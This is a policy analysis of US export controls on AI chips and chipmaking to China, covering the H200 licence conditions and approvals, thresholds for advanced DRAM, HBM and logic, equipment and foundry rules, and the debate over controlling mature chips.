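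A related condition requires the exporter to certify that it will not use foundry capacity to make chips for China if that capacity would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so they compete for capacity. As long as Nvidia is short of chips, almost any new H200 made for China arguably displaces a chip that an American would have bought. A strict reading of the condition would therefore block most new production for China and allow little more than the sale of existing stock.

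IAPS doubts that BIS can check either certification. An American company whose order is late can complain, but it would have to show that sales to China caused the delay. Foundry capacity is even harder to check, because BIS cannot see TSMC's order books and TSMC has no incentive to report how it divides its production. Exporters have a strong incentive to certify. BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours a year for about 100 additional applications, or 17 minutes each, which suggests that it did not expect much market analysis.

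BIS could have set a condition that was easier to verify, such as limiting exports to chips made before a certain date or requiring exporters to publish their delivery times for American customers.

### Screening customers who are out of reach

The largest group of conditions concerns who will use the chips. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, or for anyone on the Entity List;
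- describe how the buyer will protect the chips physically and screen its own customers;
- list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia and six other countries, or whose parent companies are;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, or give a prohibited user remote access to a model trained on them.

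These conditions protect against military use more directly than the others. They also rely on Nvidia and its Chinese customers to tell civilian users from military ones, although BIS had made its control countrywide because that is hard to do.

Some of the terms are also hard to reconcile with how Chinese AI companies work. A large cloud provider has many customers, and they keep changing, so any customer list it gives BIS will soon be out of date. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the rule would require it to get BIS's permission before publishing the weights of a model trained on these chips, since anyone can download them. Strict enforcement would weaken Huang's case for the sales, which relies on Chinese developers publishing their models.

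IAPS calls the requirements sound but thinks BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. The H200 has no remote off switch. BIS is unlikely to notice when someone copies model weights across a network in Shanghai, and IAPS cites a description of BIS enforcement as relying on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". Threatening to refuse further sales does little to deter a company that has already bought all the chips it needs.

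BIS can also threaten to put a buyer on the Entity List, an option IAPS does not discuss. Being listed would hurt a company like Tencent far more than losing its H200s, but Tencent might not believe the threat. According to Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS could also keep some leverage by licensing chips in small batches and approving each batch only after inspectors had seen the previous one in place, provided that Beijing let them in.

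### The laboratory and the tariff

The American laboratory that tests each shipment must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. It chooses the samples itself, must test them in the United States and must have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time.

Testing is the easiest condition to enforce because it happens in the United States before the buyer receives the chips. It protects against a seller shipping a faster chip than it declared, which is a modest risk with the H200 because the chip is mass-produced and engineers know its performance well. BIS said in a press release that the tests would verify "performance and security", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), but the rule names only measurements of performance.

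The testing requirement also lets the government collect the promised 25 per cent as the chips enter the country and call it a tax on imports, and this effect may matter more. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring it to the United States for testing. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's summary, describes how the chip is imported, charged a 25 per cent tariff, and then exported under the licence.

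It is uncertain whether courts would accept that label. Trump imposed the tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States to other countries. A challenger could argue that a duty aimed at goods bound for export is in substance an export tax, even if it is collected on import. IAPS also expects the arrangement to be legally vulnerable, but notes again that the companies paying the tariff gain from the sales and probably won't sue.

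IAPS estimated that the tariff would raise at most about $6.75 billion, or 0.13 per cent of annual federal tax revenue. That is too little to justify the sales if they are dangerous.

### Sales from outside the United States

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, which include direct shipments from Taiwan to Shenzhen, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. The re-export rule makes sense as a way to ensure that every chip goes through the American laboratory and US customs. It also stops a dealer in Singapore from using the new policy to sell old stock.

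The rule on Chinese-owned buyers abroad is harder to explain, and BIS gave no reason for keeping it. American officials could probably inspect a Chinese company's data centre more easily in Malaysia than in Inner Mongolia. But a Chinese company that could buy in both places might build up computing power faster, because electricity and Chinese import rules would limit it less.

### What BIS approved

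Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told a House hearing that the department had not approved any H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China nearly three months*. By May, the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

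Representative Brian Mast made the numbers public on 19 November 2026, when he released licence records under a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had opposed unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips to China and sponsored a bill that would let Congress block such exports. In the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), he called the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

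News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. BIS approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD together, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Washington Post's figure of almost 580,000 covers Nvidia alone. Bloomberg's report of 19 November, which ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) summarises, gave 272,000 for four companies that are on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military:

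| Company | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 950,000 | 75,000 | Since June 2026, after a brief listing in February |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Since June 2026, after a brief listing in February |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Since June 2026, after a brief listing in February |

Only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when BIS approved its purchases. The list does not itself forbid exports, and its criteria differ from the EAR's definition of a military end user. Still, the Commerce Department accepted that Tencent's chips were not for military use even though the Pentagon had judged the company to be a Chinese military company.

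BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, but the cap would have forced it to refuse most of the rest. If the roughly 300,000 AMD chips approved were all MI325Xs, the combined TPP of all approved chips equalled that of about 980,000 H200s, close to the whole allowance IAPS had estimated. AMD could ship its share only if American customers had bought about 600,000 of the same chip.

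The records also raised doubts about screening. The committee said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times reported earlier in November that the department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted Wise Road, to assemble H200 servers. A visit before BIS approved the licence would have revealed the empty office, although that doesn't prove smuggling.

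### What reached China

The records listed the licences as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), and very little shipped for months. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

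By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong was a convenient place to keep those chips because they could still qualify for the easier review there. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, less than the 150,000 in Tencent's American licence.

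In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, the price implied by IAPS's revenue estimate, that is around 80,000 chips, which fits the companies' reported purchases better than the reported stock in Hong Kong. That stock would be worth about $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold or the reported number is too high.

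Even $2.4 billion was only 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. The tariff on those sales would have been about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Stopping the sales required no change to BIS's licensing policy, and Nvidia could resume them under the same policy if Beijing admitted the chips.

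## Drawing the line in chip manufacturing: process, memory and equipment

Beijing can turn away American chips without running short only if Chinese factories can make replacements. Domestic production can also undo chip controls faster than any single export licence can. The main die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 665 square millimetres, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of them. If a Chinese production line processed 10,000 wafers a month and half the dies worked, it would make 400,000 working dies a month, enough for 200,000 of the two-die Ascend 910C. At that rate, it would take less than five months to match the number of American chips that BIS approved for China, 880,000, provided Huawei could also get enough memory.

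The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked controls on chips to controls on chip manufacturing from the start. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes domestic production as "another means to obtain" the chips that the October 2022 rule restricted. But officials can't apply total processing performance to a factory, because the same line can make a phone processor one week and an AI chip the next. They have to measure the manufacturing process, the memory or the machines instead.

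### What counts as an advanced-node chip

The EAR have a separate test for each of the three main kinds of chip:

| Kind of chip | What it does | Advanced-node if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processes data | Non-planar transistors, or a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer |
| NAND flash | Stores data without power | 128 or more layers of memory cells |
| DRAM | Holds the data a processor is working on | A cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die |

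Process names no longer match any dimension on a logic chip, so it is useful to test for transistor shape instead. A foundry that renamed its 14-nanometre process "22-nanometre" would still be making upright transistors. For flash memory, the number of layers is a useful test because makers add capacity mostly by stacking more of them, and anyone who cuts a chip open can count them.

Advanced DRAM has been harder to define, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test twice in seven weeks. Until December 2024, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines in the circuit, was 18 nanometres or less. BIS found that factories could make memory much denser while staying above that threshold, by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking the dies. A conventional DRAM cell has an area of six times the half-pitch squared, or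 0.0019 square micrometres at 18 nanometres. A newer layout needs only four times the half-pitch squared, so a factory could stay at 20 nanometres, outside the old definition, and still shrink the cell to 0.0016 square micrometres.

The December rule therefore used the area of the cell itself, with a limit of 0.0019 square micrometres, and added a density limit of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS said it intended to prevent future workarounds, especially for producing HBM, without changing the controls' current impact. In January 2025 it tightened both limits to the current figures and added the test for vertical connections. HBM dies need thousands of these connections to carry data up and down the stack, while ordinary DRAM needs few or none.

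The new figures mattered for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which BIS had left off the Entity List in December. According to the research firm TechInsights, the company had begun selling memory with a cell of about 0.0020 square micrometres. That cell is slightly too large to be covered by the December controls but well within the range covered by January's.

### Measuring memory by bandwidth per area

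A second threshold applies to HBM as a product. Under paragraph 3A090.c, a stack needs a licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or its package in square millimetres

A stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, moves about 819 GB/s and covers roughly 110 square millimetres. Its density is about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre, nearly four times the limit. GDDR6 graphics memory moves about 64 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, so its density is under 0.4 and the control doesn't cover it. Dividing by area also stops a maker from avoiding the control by using two half-sized stacks that each run at half the speed, since the density would be the same.

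The controls are looser for older HBM. An early HBM2 stack provides 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimetres, or about 2.8 GB/s per square millimetre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), a slide presentation on the December rule, sellers from the United States and close allies may ship stacks below 3.3 without an individual licence under certain conditions. They can't sell through distributors or send the stacks for packaging at a Chinese plant that makes advanced-node chips. Some packagers must return the finished product to the seller, who then delivers it to the buyer.

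These conditions are meant to track loose memory stacks. Once a packager joins the memory to a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies, and the licence requirement depends on the finished chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in April 2025 that Huawei was exploiting this. By its account, a design company had HBM attached to a cheap processor with weak solder and shipped the package legally to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory.

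### Listed tools and unlisted ones

Most equipment controls begin with a list in which BIS names the types of machine that matter for advanced chips and gives a technical limit for each. In December 2024 it added 24 types, covering etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, inspection and cleaning. It also moved some older entries into two new ones, 3B993 and 3B994, so that it could treat groups of tools differently.

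The strictest lithography limit covers every machine that uses light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes all extreme-ultraviolet machines. It also covers 193-nanometre machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller and have an overlay (the error in lining up one pattern with another) of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML's NXT:2000i, with an overlay of about 1.4 nanometres, is covered. Its older NXT:1980i, at about 1.6, falls under entry 3B993, which covers overlays of up to 2.4 nanometres.

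Section 744.23 of the EAR adds an end-use rule because no list can include everything a factory needs. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if it knows the item will help to develop or produce chips at a plant in China that makes advanced-node chips. The rule can cover a vacuum pump or a bottle of cleaning fluid. If the exporter knows the plant makes chips but not which kind, it needs a licence only for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. The rule also covers design software when the exporter knows a customer will use it for an advanced-node chip to be made in China.

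Whether this rule applied to CXMT's suppliers depended on the definition of DRAM. After January 2025, a supplier who knew that a CXMT plant was making the new memory needed a licence even for unlisted goods, although CXMT was still not on the Entity List.

### How one machine prints both kinds of chip

Immersion lithography is the hardest case for any of these lists. The machine shines 193-nanometre light through a lens and a thin film of water onto the wafer. The narrowest half-pitch it can print in a single exposure depends on the wavelength, the lens's numerical aperture (its ability to gather light from wide angles) and a factor that cannot go below 0.25:

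Half-pitch = 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, called the pitch, can therefore be no smaller than about 72 nanometres, and factories seldom go below 76. The tightest wires on a 28-nanometre chip have a pitch of about 90 nanometres, so one exposure is enough. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process had a wire pitch of 40 nanometres and a transistor fin pitch of 30, both well below the limit, yet TSMC began mass production in 2018 using only immersion machines.

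It did so by printing wide patterns and then multiplying the lines. In the most common method, self-aligned double patterning, the factory:

1. covers the wafer with a sacrificial layer and prints lines on it at a pitch of 80 nanometres;
2. etches away the gaps, which leaves a row of temporary ridges;
3. deposits a thin, even film over the tops and sides of the ridges;
4. etches straight down, so that the film survives only on the sides;
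5. removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for every line it printed;
6. uses those walls as a stencil to etch lines at a pitch of 40 nanometres into the layer below.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 doubles the lines again, which takes a 120-nanometre pattern to 60 and then to 30. The factory still has to cut the lines to length, using further exposures that must land within a nanometre or two of the right place. A more direct method skips the ridges and prints half the lines, then prints the other half between them. An error of 2 nanometres takes up a tenth of a 20-nanometre gap, which is why BIS based its limit on overlay.

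The extra steps take time and money. ASML once estimated that the most demanding layers of a 7-nanometre chip would take 34 exposures on immersion machines, compared with 6 at 28 nanometres. On those figures, a machine that can supply a 28-nanometre line with 60,000 wafers a month could supply a 7-nanometre line with fewer than 11,000. Each extra step also adds another chance of ruining the wafer. But the lithography machine needs no modification, and the doubling happens in deposition and etching tools. SMIC used this approach to make the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023.

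### Lines around tools, factories and countries

If a Chinese company orders an NXT:1980i and says it will use it to make 28-nanometre car chips, officials could decide whether to allow the export based on the machine, the building it is going to or the country.

A control based on the tool's specifications is the easiest to apply, because the exporter can read the overlay from a data sheet. It works very well for extreme-ultraviolet machines, because few makers of mature chips would want one. It works badly for the 1980i, because an overlay limit high enough to cover the machine also denies it to the car-chip maker, while a lower limit lets SMIC buy the same model. A machine's specifications can also change after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns suppliers to be suspicious when a customer asks for service on a machine that a third party has upgraded for more advanced work.

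If controls applied to particular factories, a supplier could sell a machine to a car-chip maker but not to SMIC's advanced plants. In December 2024 BIS marked 16 organisations on the Entity List for stricter equipment rules, including rules on foreign-made tools. It also created a licence exception for plants that are under restrictions but don't currently make advanced-node chips, though only one organisation qualified at first. A supplier using the exception must notify BIS 45 days before shipping older equipment to such a plant, report the installation within 30 days and confirm each year that the plant is not using it to make advanced-node chips.

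This approach depends on knowing what happens inside a building. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company could order tools for a mature plant and send the wafers next door. A warning added in December 2024 tells exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one advanced facility unless they can show otherwise. Other warnings suggest what officials had seen or feared: a mature plant that orders advanced tools, a distributor with no factory that orders a machine normally built for a particular user, and a new customer whose senior engineers come from a company on the Entity List. None of these warnings helps much if a plant does make car chips for two years and then converts to advanced production.

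Countrywide controls avoid these problems because the same rule applies to every plant in China. The United States already applies such controls to extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and the most accurate immersion machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend them to more tools. These controls also burden ordinary chipmakers, including foreign ones. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. The United States let both import American tools under standing authorisations until the end of 2025, then replaced these with annual approvals. A countrywide ban also gives every Chinese chipmaker, whether it makes mature or advanced chips, a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

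An export ban also does not affect machines already in China. The country's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, as buyers stocked up ahead of Dutch restrictions. The owners can switch those machines from making mature chips to making advanced ones without any further exports.

BIS combined the three approaches, acknowledging that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex". In principle, controls on specific factories fit a military purpose best because they spare most civilian production, but they also rely most on information that Chinese companies have reason to hide. For a tool as flexible as an immersion lithography machine, a country-wide control is the only kind that a determined buyer can't evade by changing the name on the order.

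### Parts and servicing

Even under a complete ban on machine exports, Chinese companies could still build their own machines, but they need foreign parts to do so. The end-use rule requires a licence for parts bound for Chinese companies that develop or produce listed chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 BIS clarified that this applies even if the part first goes into a component made in a third country. But the requirement covers only parts on the Commerce Control List, which leaves out the thousands of ordinary valves, bearings and cables that an equipment maker needs.

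Restricting service gives more control over machines already in China, because they lose accuracy without spare parts and regular adjustment. A supplier breaks the rules if it knowingly services a machine that reached its owner without a required licence, so BIS tells suppliers to check the machine's history first. BIS also gives a software key the same classification as the machine or program it unlocks, so a company cannot assume that renewing a key is exempt from controls. Refusing to service machines sold legally before the rules changed is harder to justify to the customer and to the supplier's own government. It may also be the quickest way to reduce output at an advanced plant, but if it succeeds, Chinese engineers learn to do the work themselves.

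### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

All these controls depend on Chinese AI companies having to use Chinese factories. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the main die. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. In March 2025, Gregory Allen, an analyst in Washington, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs.

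A customer only had to give TSMC a false account of who the chip was for and how fast it would be, rather than smuggle a machine or master repeated patterning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to guard against this in October 2023 by warning foundries about designs that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. Nvidia's L4 is one such chip, with about 36 billion transistors and no HBM.

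Foundries also had trouble checking what customers told them. A contract might forbid them to study the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast a chip will run. A customer could also order modest dies from a foundry and have another company package several together. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, BIS wanted "direct visibility" instead of relying on a designer's word.

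### Presumed to be an AI chip

The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. BIS chose the process because the foundry always knows it. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

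- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has authorised status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the same count.

For chips without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry can estimate the count without opening the design file by multiplying the total die area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres. At 16 nanometres, with about 29 million per square millimetre, it would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than any die a lithography machine can print. The count includes every die in the package,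 so splitting a design into smaller dies doesn't keep it under the limit unless someone outside the system assembles them.

Transistor count is a crude substitute for performance, but customers can't easily lie about the count. It doesn't distinguish a large phone processor from an AI chip of the same size, and the planned increase in the limit to 40 billion would let a design like the L4 pass the transistor test. A foundry that knew such a chip's real performance would still need a licence to ship it to China.

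Authorised status mostly spared designers from Taiwan and allied countries while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its approved list. The status comes with quarterly reports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. It was to become temporary on 13 April 2026, lasting 180 days from a designer's application for approval. BIS postponed that change to 31 December in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), saying that applicants needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications.

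### The routes that closed in November 2026

Only the two routes based on transistor counts mattered for Chinese designers. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has about 19 billion transistors and would have qualified easily. Some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to a source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

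The rule that took effect that day closed both routes to many designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, the change applies to designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, another country of concern, or one of five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS brought under its AI chip controls the same day. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or a licence. The article says the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in South-East Asia and splitting designs to stay under the transistor limit. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, and the article reports concern that they and Samsung's foundry will lose business.

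The change catches many harmless chips. A Malaysian start-up with no Chinese owners can no longer rely on its foundry's transistor count, and neither can Xiaomi, even though its chip's 19 billion transistors are still below the limit. For these customers, BIS now in effect relies on its own judgement of the company instead of the count. That is reasonable if designers were secretly combining small dies, but BIS will have to review far more ordinary designs.

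TSMC responded within a day. The Straits Times reported that the company told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, and to look into customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Taiwan, Europe or the United States. No mainland Chinese company is on the approved list. Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips contain no HBM and need no advanced packaging.

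## Deciding how far to control mature chips

US export controls mostly don't cover mature chips, which switch power, read sensors and run motors, so TSMC can still make chips for Chinese designers on its older processes. Controls strict enough to disrupt missile production would also affect washing-machine factories, so officials have to decide whether the military gain justifies the harm to civilian manufacturers.

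### Where the definitions differ

American law has no single definition of a mature chip. Some rules classify chips by manufacturing process, while others use the customs code or the manufacturer, regardless of process.

| Rule | Chips it applies to |
|---|---|
| EAR controls on advanced-node logic chips | 16/14 nanometres or finer, or any process with non-planar transistors |
| CHIPS Act exceptions for "legacy" logic chips | Planar transistors with a gate length of 28 nanometres or more |
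| Section 301 tariff on Chinese semiconductors | Every generation, under 18 tariff codes |
| Federal procurement ban | Every generation, from SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and other companies that officials may add |
| US controls on Russia | Every generation, by customs code |

A planar 22-nanometre chip falls between the first two rules because it is too fine to be "legacy" and too coarse to be "advanced-node". Companies asked the Commerce Department to count improved versions of the 28-nanometre process as legacy. The CHIPS Program Office (2023) refused because a subsidised company could then develop such a version for use in China and expand the capacity that Congress wanted to limit.

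A memory chip can be legacy under one definition and advanced under another. Under *Legacy semiconductor* in the eCFR, DRAM is legacy if its half-pitch is above 18 nanometres. The size of CXMT's newer memory cell implies a half-pitch of about 18.3 nanometres, assuming a conventional layout. That is just above the legacy threshold, but the EAR treat the same chip as advanced-node.

The Commerce Department also classes some mature chips, including those built to survive intense radiation, as critical to national security.

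### What China can still buy

A Chinese appliance maker can import ordinary American microcontrollers without a licence. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, told Nikkei that the United States would not extend its controls to mature chips, according to 3DTested's *US won't restrict exports of 'mature chips' to China*. The Trump administration has kept that policy, and the November 2026 rule again dealt with advanced chips.

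The exceptions depend on the buyer, the use or the equipment. Huawei needs a licence for almost anything subject to the EAR. So does SMIC, but when BIS listed the company in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. An exporter also needs a licence for certain common electronic parts if it knows they are for a Chinese military user, and for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for Chinese military intelligence. The most accurate immersion lithography tools need a licence even for a mature plant because an advanced plant could also use them.

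The CHIPS Act takes a similarly lenient approach to chipmakers that accept American subsidies. They can keep running their existing legacy plants in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, supported this exception in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) as necessary to avoid disrupting global supply. Subsidised chipmakers can also build new legacy plants in China if buyers there use at least 85 per cent of the output by value. Some companies wanted a threshold of 50 per cent, but the CHIPS Program Office feared that this would indirectly finance a surplus of Chinese-made chips.

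### Ordinary chips for Russia

The United States and its allies took a much stricter approach to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. With the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, BIS drew up a list of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) contains 50 customs codes in four tiers:

- Tier 1 has four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia can hardly make for itself and few other companies supply.
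- Tier 2 has five codes for other electronics, such as ceramic capacitors and navigation equipment.
- Tier 3 covers further parts with more suppliers, from transistors to ball bearings.
- Tier 4 covers machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics.

The codes do not depend on performance. Code 8542.31 covers processors of every kind, from the one in a toaster to Nvidia's H100. Every item on the list needs a licence to be sent to Russia or Belarus, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023). The listed items are priorities within a much wider set of controlled goods. In one later rule alone, *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus*, BIS extended the licence requirement to 522 more codes for industrial goods.

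The list reflects what investigators found in wreckage. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and its partners examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. They found at least 450 different foreign-made electronic components, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). Two American makers of mostly mature chips, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western components (Euronews, 2022). Many of the parts are also used in household goods such as microwaves and had not been under export controls (Reuters, *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says*, 2022).

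These findings show that Russian weapons makers used Western chips, but not that sellers broke any rule. Russia could have legally bought many of the parts years earlier. A count of components also doesn't show which ones Russia would struggle to replace.

Trade data are a better guide to the controls' effect. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods were only about 10 per cent lower by value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion. Direct shipments from the sanctioning countries had collapsed, but dealers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had taken over much of the trade, often selling Western-branded goods.

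Russia's import totals in dollars understate the effect of the controls, because Russia paid much more for what it got. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other customers. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 per cent by value but fell 13 per cent by volume. If all of Russia's suppliers had raised prices by 87 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in the value of its imports would mean that their volume had roughly halved.

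Even so, a weapons maker will pay double for a five-dollar chip in a missile that costs millions. The controls raised Russia's costs, caused delays, and probably forced some factories to accept worse parts, but the trade data can't show how many fewer missiles Russia built as a result.

China would be a far harder target than Russia was. Russia had bought less than 0.1 per cent of the world's chips, so Western companies lost very little when they gave up the market. China buys nearly a third, and it also makes mature chips in huge quantities. It has become one of Russia's main sources of the goods the United States would be trying to withhold from China.

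### Chips in Chinese weapons

The strongest military argument for extending controls to mature chips is that weapons use them. A cruise missile needs chips to convert signals, regulate power and steer, and most of these are mature. If the controls are meant to keep chips out of weapons, it seems odd to restrict a data-centre chip that may never reach the army while selling parts that certainly could.

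But weapons need very few mature chips. If China built 10,000 missiles a year with 500 imported chips in each, it would need 5 million chips. It imported 479.5 billion chips in 2023, according to the Chinese customs figures in Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a 2024 report on Chinese mature chips, so the missiles would use about one in every 96,000. Even if a control stopped 99 per cent of the imports, the remainder would be more than 900 times what the missile factories needed, and the government could give those factories priority.

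The harm to civilian industry would be large by comparison. Chinese factories put these chips into cars, medical devices and appliances sold worldwide. American chipmakers would lose customers to European, Japanese and Chinese competitors that make similar parts. Congress made the same point about easily replaced goods in section 1752. Texas Instruments earned about a fifth of its 2024 revenue from customers based in China.

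The objection is weaker for unusual parts, such as radiation-hardened chips or very precise signal converters, which have few makers and few civilian buyers. The EAR already restrict many of these. Officials could restrict more of them, part by part, without affecting trade in ordinary chips.

A supporter of wider controls might reply that even small delays and bad parts would matter in a long war, as they may have for Russia. That is a good reason to prepare such controls for wartime, but imposing them now would give China years to find replacements. Rhodium Group cites estimates that Chinese companies had already raised their share of domestic sales of analogue chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature, from about 6 per cent in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2022.

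### Overcapacity and dependence

A separate argument is about the chips China sells. In a submission to the US Trade Representative, SIA (2025) compared China's chip policies to the ones that led to excess capacity, dumping and dependence in steel, solar panels and batteries. On this view, state-funded factories will push prices down until foreign companies stop investing, and Beijing will then be able to threaten to cut off supplies.

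Rhodium Group reported that China made about 31 per cent of the world's legacy chips at the end of 2023, up from 17 per cent in 2015, and planned to add more capacity than the rest of the world combined. According to industry reports, Chinese foundries were winning customers with low prices, and competitors cut theirs by 10 to 30 per cent in response. But Rhodium Group found the evidence of overcapacity inconclusive, because the main Chinese foundries were using about the same share of their capacity as the global average.

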